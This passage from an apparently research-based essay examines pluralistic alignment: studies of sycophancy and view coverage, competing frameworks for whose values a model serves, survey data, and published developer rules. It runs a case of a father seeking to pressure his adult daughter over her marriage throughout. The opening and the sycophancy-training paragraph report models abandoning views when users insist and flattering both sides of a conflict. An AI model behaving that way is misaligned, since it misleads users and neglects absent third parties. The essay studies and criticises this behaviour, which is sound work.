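The repair scores are even less reliable. Only 11.6% of Claude's second answers acknowledged the limits of a view, and every other answer must score 0. The average over all 198 conversations therefore can't exceed 0.116, yet the paper reports 0.21. After the user insisted, the share of answers acknowledging limits fell from 24.7% to 11.6%. This is the most direct evidence that the model dropped views, but about three-quarters of its first answers hadn't acknowledged limits either.

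Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and measured how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. The range of views comes from Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male, but that matters less when comparing two versions of the same prompt.

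Users sometimes want a narrower answer. If a Catholic asks how her church mourns the dead, she is asking the model to answer from within her faith, and leaving out secular views is a good example of steerable pluralism. But if she asks whether counselling is worthless and insists that it is, leaving out the evidence in its favour doesn't help her, because she has revealed a belief without asking the model to answer from within it.

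Training can reduce a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested its method on personal conflicts, each described once from each person's side. A model that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one of them. The model trained with this method cleared both narrators less often than the other models compared, and it blamed both about as often as it cleared both.

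## Which differences a model should respect, and who decides

In many personal conflicts, only one side talks to the model. Suppose a father writes that his 26-year-old daughter is engaged to a man her family has not approved. In some communities parents expect a say in an adult child's marriage, and in others most people think parents should stay out of it. The daughter, who isn't part of the conversation, will have to live with the outcome.

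The father might want a letter asking his daughter to meet a man the family prefers. He might want a plan for withholding her university fees until she ends the engagement. Or he might ask how to keep her passport from her so she can't leave to marry abroad.

A model can represent the father's view without doing any of this. It can predict how parents in his community would answer a survey, explain their reasons, or argue their case when asked. A model that correctly predicted Kenyans' survey answers about wife-beating would not be recommending it. Better methods can help a model represent views, but someone still has to decide which views it should act on. Researchers have defended four broad answers.

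### Following preferences as they are

One answer is that a model should give people what they prefer, and combine their preferences when they conflict. Companies then don't have to judge whose way of life is better, and supporters see this as the most democratic option because everyone's preferences count.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this view but set out the main theoretical argument for it, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, has preferences consistent enough for numbers to represent them. Suppose also that everyone holds the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The value the system gives an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the values that people give it:

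U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would be should treat each possibility as equally likely.

Equal weights do not guarantee the daughter much protection. If each parent values stopping the marriage at 0.6 and she values it at −1, the sum is 0.2, so the system should help stop it. If she values it at −1.3, the sum is −0.1 and the system should not help. This calculation requires measuring her loss and her parents' gain on the same scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification that the theory doesn't provide. A chatbot that follows only its user's preferences doesn't count hers at all.

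People's answers also depend on how they understand the question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but some of them might still think that authors should be able to refuse. A developer could therefore give authors a veto, or give extra weight to the people a decision affects most, such as the daughter in the father's case.

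The same paper disputes that current training averages preferences. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about a standard rather than about what they want for themselves. This correction is fair, but pooling is still a problem. If annotators disagree about whether the plan to withhold fees is harmful, combining their votes settles a moral disagreement by the number of people on each side.

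### Allowing differences within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, accept that people legitimately want different things and would let each user adapt a model, within limits. They argue that models already fit somebody's preferences, and that these people are few. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 supplied 80%. Their framework has three tiers:

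- **Tier One** covers responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block them.
- **Tier Two** covers restrictions and requirements that the model's provider, or a business that builds a product on the model, chooses to add. A business might require several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
- **Tier Three** covers the user's own preferences.

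A lower tier can't override a higher one. A user could have a rude or sarcastic model, but not a racist one if a company has ruled that out. The limits are meant to reduce the risks of personalisation, which include reinforcing users' biases and dividing society into groups that no longer hear each other's views.

In the father's case, the framework would block threats against his daughter everywhere, and advice on keeping her passport wherever that is illegal. But Tier One depends on the jurisdiction, so it protects her least where the law protects her least, such as in a country where a woman needs a guardian's permission to marry. A developer could use human rights as the limit instead. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, which rules out forcing her to marry. It doesn't settle how much pressure a parent may apply, so the plan to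 withhold her fees would still fall under Tier Two.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for deciding what belongs in each tier beyond what the law forbids. They suggest, for example, that a model might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. That limit is itself a political choice, though many people would accept it. The framework also gives most power to the company at the top, because its restrictions apply to every product built on its model. And it can't stop someone who downloads an open model from removing the restrictions.

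### Negotiating standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target with standards suited to an AI system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, whatever its passengers prefer. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which they describe in four parts:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one situation applies in another.
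- It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.
- It respects her values, which can matter more than her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

The people affected would negotiate the standards. The argument is that this is more realistic than maximising everybody's preferences, because people who rank outcomes differently can still agree on rules. It also requires less of developers, who don't need to be impartially devoted to humanity's good if everyone gains from the rules. The father might accept a rule against helping one adult coerce another because his daughter, his employer and his neighbours have assistants that could otherwise help them coerce him.

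In his case, a good assistant would probably help with the letter and ask what worries him about the engagement. It might point out that he could lose his relationship with his daughter if he withholds the fees. A matchmaking service for families could have different standards from a legal adviser, as long as both respect the daughter's interests. This would allow more cultural variety than a single rule for all systems.

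It is hard to decide who should negotiate the standard. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, role, expertise or responsibilities a decision materially affects. The daughter clearly qualifies, but so do her parents and her fiancé, and the definition doesn't determine how much each should count. A standard negotiated by heads of households might well give parents a veto.

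Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have two replies. Where people can't agree and a system barely affects outsiders, each group can have its own system. Where outsiders could suffer, developers can look for a standard that everyone would agree to under fair conditions and that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard would exclude a rule the daughter has good reason to refuse. But her father may think it is unreasonable to reject her parents' judgment, so people must share some idea of what is reasonable before they negotiate.

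In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) compares an AI system facing such conflicts to an employee with several employers who want different things, and argues that no design can satisfy them all. He concludes that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, and that they need ways for affected people to contest the result. This matters for the daughter, who may never learn that a chatbot advised her father.

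Current models seem poor at recognising these situations. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the answers recognised and handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. They built the set to demonstrate a gap in ordinary testing, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models fail in everyday use.

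### Training towards shared aspirations

Negotiation can produce a bad standard if the negotiators hold harmful values. Kazeev and Phan (2026) make this objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue that even sincere, widely shared preferences can harm the people who hold them, and that developers should train models towards what people aspire to on reflection. For example, people say they want accurate answers but often reward answers that agree with them.

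They propose a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model should pursue competence, meaning that its advice works, but it may not sacrifice any of the three for a better result. An assistant may help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not tell a user a comforting lie, even if the lie would help him stick to a medical treatment.

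Models should adapt freely to surface cultural conventions such as date formats, holidays and levels of formality. They should also adapt to how a culture weighs competing values, such as individualism and collectivism, where no outside evidence shows that one side is right. They should not adapt to values that breach this floor. For example, a model should not help a user arrange a bribe, even in a place where officials expect one.

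Kazeev and Phan support the argument with survey results of varying strength. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable, which suggests some tolerance of bribery. They also cite the 68% of Europeans who agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can believe that and still hate it. Their figures on children are more troubling. In a given month, about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline, and roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Those adults are a minority worldwide but a majority in some countries, where a model that matched local opinion would recommend hitting children.

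Kazeev and Phan address the obvious objection that the floor reflects Western values. They argue that each part of it is judged by a standard other than popularity, such as whether a claim matches reality or whether advice gets results. They admit that choosing such standards is itself part of a tradition, but say that developers have already accepted them in practice.

The marriage case raises a different problem because the floor does little to protect third parties. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal, and the father's goal is to stop the wedding. A plan to withhold fees could be effective, honest, accurate and legal. Kazeev and Phan also treat the trade-off between individualism and collectivism as legitimate, and call it incompetent to give collectivist users individualist career advice. They say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers should remain. Protecting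 third parties would depend mostly on those limits, but the four parts of the floor don't determine where to draw them. Hitting children raises the same problem, since parents may lawfully do it at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy requires a model to report the evidence of harm, but a parent could accept that evidence and still value obedience more.

The table shows how each approach would probably treat the father's requests.

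| Approach | Letter asking her to meet another man | Plan to withhold her fees | Keeping her passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's preferences | Help | Help | Help |
| Combine everyone's preferences | Probably help | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Bounded personalisation | Help | Depends on company rules | Refuse where illegal |
| Negotiated standards | Help, while respecting her choice | Depends on the agreement | Probably refuse |
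| Fixed floor | Help, without false claims | Allowed by the floor if legal | Refuse where illegal |

The approaches largely agree about the letter, but only the first would help with the passport regardless of the law and the daughter's wishes. They give little guidance on the fees, where the pressure is legal but serious, and much real cultural disagreement about families involves pressure of this kind. A father and daughter might describe the same plan differently, he as a matter of her money and she as a matter of her freedom.

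### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether people want what each approach offers, though not which approach is right. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from the 1,500 participants in PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values. The participants, from 75 countries, had each written two to five sentences about how an AI model should always behave. One researcher coded every answer using a list of values adapted from cross-cultural psychology, and a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

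| Trait | Wanted it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 23% | under 1% |
| Politeness | 22% | under 1% |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 12% | 1% |
| Presenting diverse views | 10% | under 1% |
| Behaving like a human | 9% | 5% |
| Guardrails on content | 7% | 3% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 1% | 18% |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things. Direct contradictions between people are better evidence for this than the percentages, which don't show it alone because someone who writes three sentences about accuracy may also want politeness. Some people wanted a model to sound human and give emotional support, which others found creepy, and some wanted firm guardrails, which others called censorship.

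People also meant different things by "truthful." Some meant that a model should rely on expert consensus. Others meant that it should present all sides and let them decide, or state unpopular facts that they believed others were hiding. A reward model trained on their comparisons would have to fit all of these ideas of truth with one score.

Many participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. That fits bounded personalisation well, although they had been asked to describe how behaviour should vary between contexts. The widespread dislike of influence suggests that many people would not want a model to lecture the father about individual freedom. Some might also object to a model helping him pressure his daughter, but the question didn't cover third parties.

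Only one of the 1,500 participants mentioned honouring elders, but the others may still value elders, since they were describing a machine's behaviour and not their own families. The sample was limited to English-speaking online workers, with few from Africa, Asia or South America. In exploratory comparisons, Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. The researchers had no prior hypotheses and present these differences as ideas for further study.

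People's choices can also conflict with what they say. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with models and found factual claims in 12, of which 9 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most errors. Kazeev and Phan worry about this pattern, but two cases are far too few to show how common it is.

### The rules that developers publish

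In practice, companies make most of these decisions. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

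OpenAI's Model Spec divides authority in much the same way Kirk and colleagues proposed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The main difference is that the top tier contains the company's own rules as well as legal requirements. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (October 2025) called human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission.

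Several parts of the new version bear on cultural differences. Models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person intends and prefers. They should also follow relevant social and professional norms, consider the circumstances of the people affected, and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. Each of these could apply to the father's request, but they support different responses. He and his daughter may disagree about which norms are relevant, and helping him act on his choice may limit her choices. A model that infers the family's values from its language or location may also be relying on a stereotype.

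In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A harder example would help with cases like the plan to withhold fees.

Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the 2023 version as a short list of principles that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other AI laboratories' work. One principle was to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. It was meant to correct a Western bias, but it treated most of humanity as one audience, when even a father and daughter in the same non-Western family might take offence at opposite answers.

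### Narrow on purpose

Some uniform behaviour follows directly from such rules. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an early 2025 version of the spec by who could override them. Models were to take an objective point of view by default, but users could change this. Models were also supposed to be able to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Stricter rules covered hateful content and the targeted manipulation of political views.

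A model that follows these rules may give nearly everyone the same neutral answer about abortion. It would do badly on a test of distributional pluralism, because most people are not neutral, but a low score wouldn't be evidence that averaging preferences had failed. The developer chose the neutral default, just as the Olmo 3 team chose to remove training examples that reflected Chinese political values. Critics can still object to such choices, but pooling annotators' votes more fairly would not change them.

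Researchers can partly distinguish chosen defaults from accidental ones by comparing a model's behaviour with its published rules. A rule in favour of objectivity explains why a model doesn't take sides on abortion, but it doesn't require a secular answer to a message about a loss, so a strong secular lean in such answers needs another explanation. The comparison isn't always this clear, because annotators who apply the rule may regard a secular answer as the objective one.

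Governments also impose some defaults. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. An example of the first kind is the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain information about themselves removed from search results. They think a developer can comply honestly with such a law if it interprets the law narrowly and discloses what it has done. Some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and a developer that can't avoid the subject must then obey or leave the market, however it combines preferences.

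### Asking the public

Companies have begun to ask the public about the rules for their models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the company's Model Spec. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it changed some rules where they did not. The company said it ran the survey because no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

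General agreement can hide the disagreements that matter most here. Suppose 90% of respondents agree with each rule. The other 10% could be different people each time, or the same religious community objecting to every rule about family life. Only a breakdown by group would distinguish the two. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change, so the public advised the company without sharing control.

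In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked the public for principles for training a model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a step towards negotiated standards, because people can discuss a principle more easily than thousands of separate comparisons. But as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, only Americans took part. Even if everyone in the United States had agreed, they could not have spoken for families elsewhere.

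Recruiting participants from more countries would help, but the daughter's case shows that nationality isn't enough. A panel could match every country's population and still include few people who have been in her position. If its members simply vote, parents who expect a say in their children's marriages could outnumber the adult children who object. The organisers would have to decide in advance whether the people most affected by a rule should have more votes, a veto, or only a chance to explain their objections.
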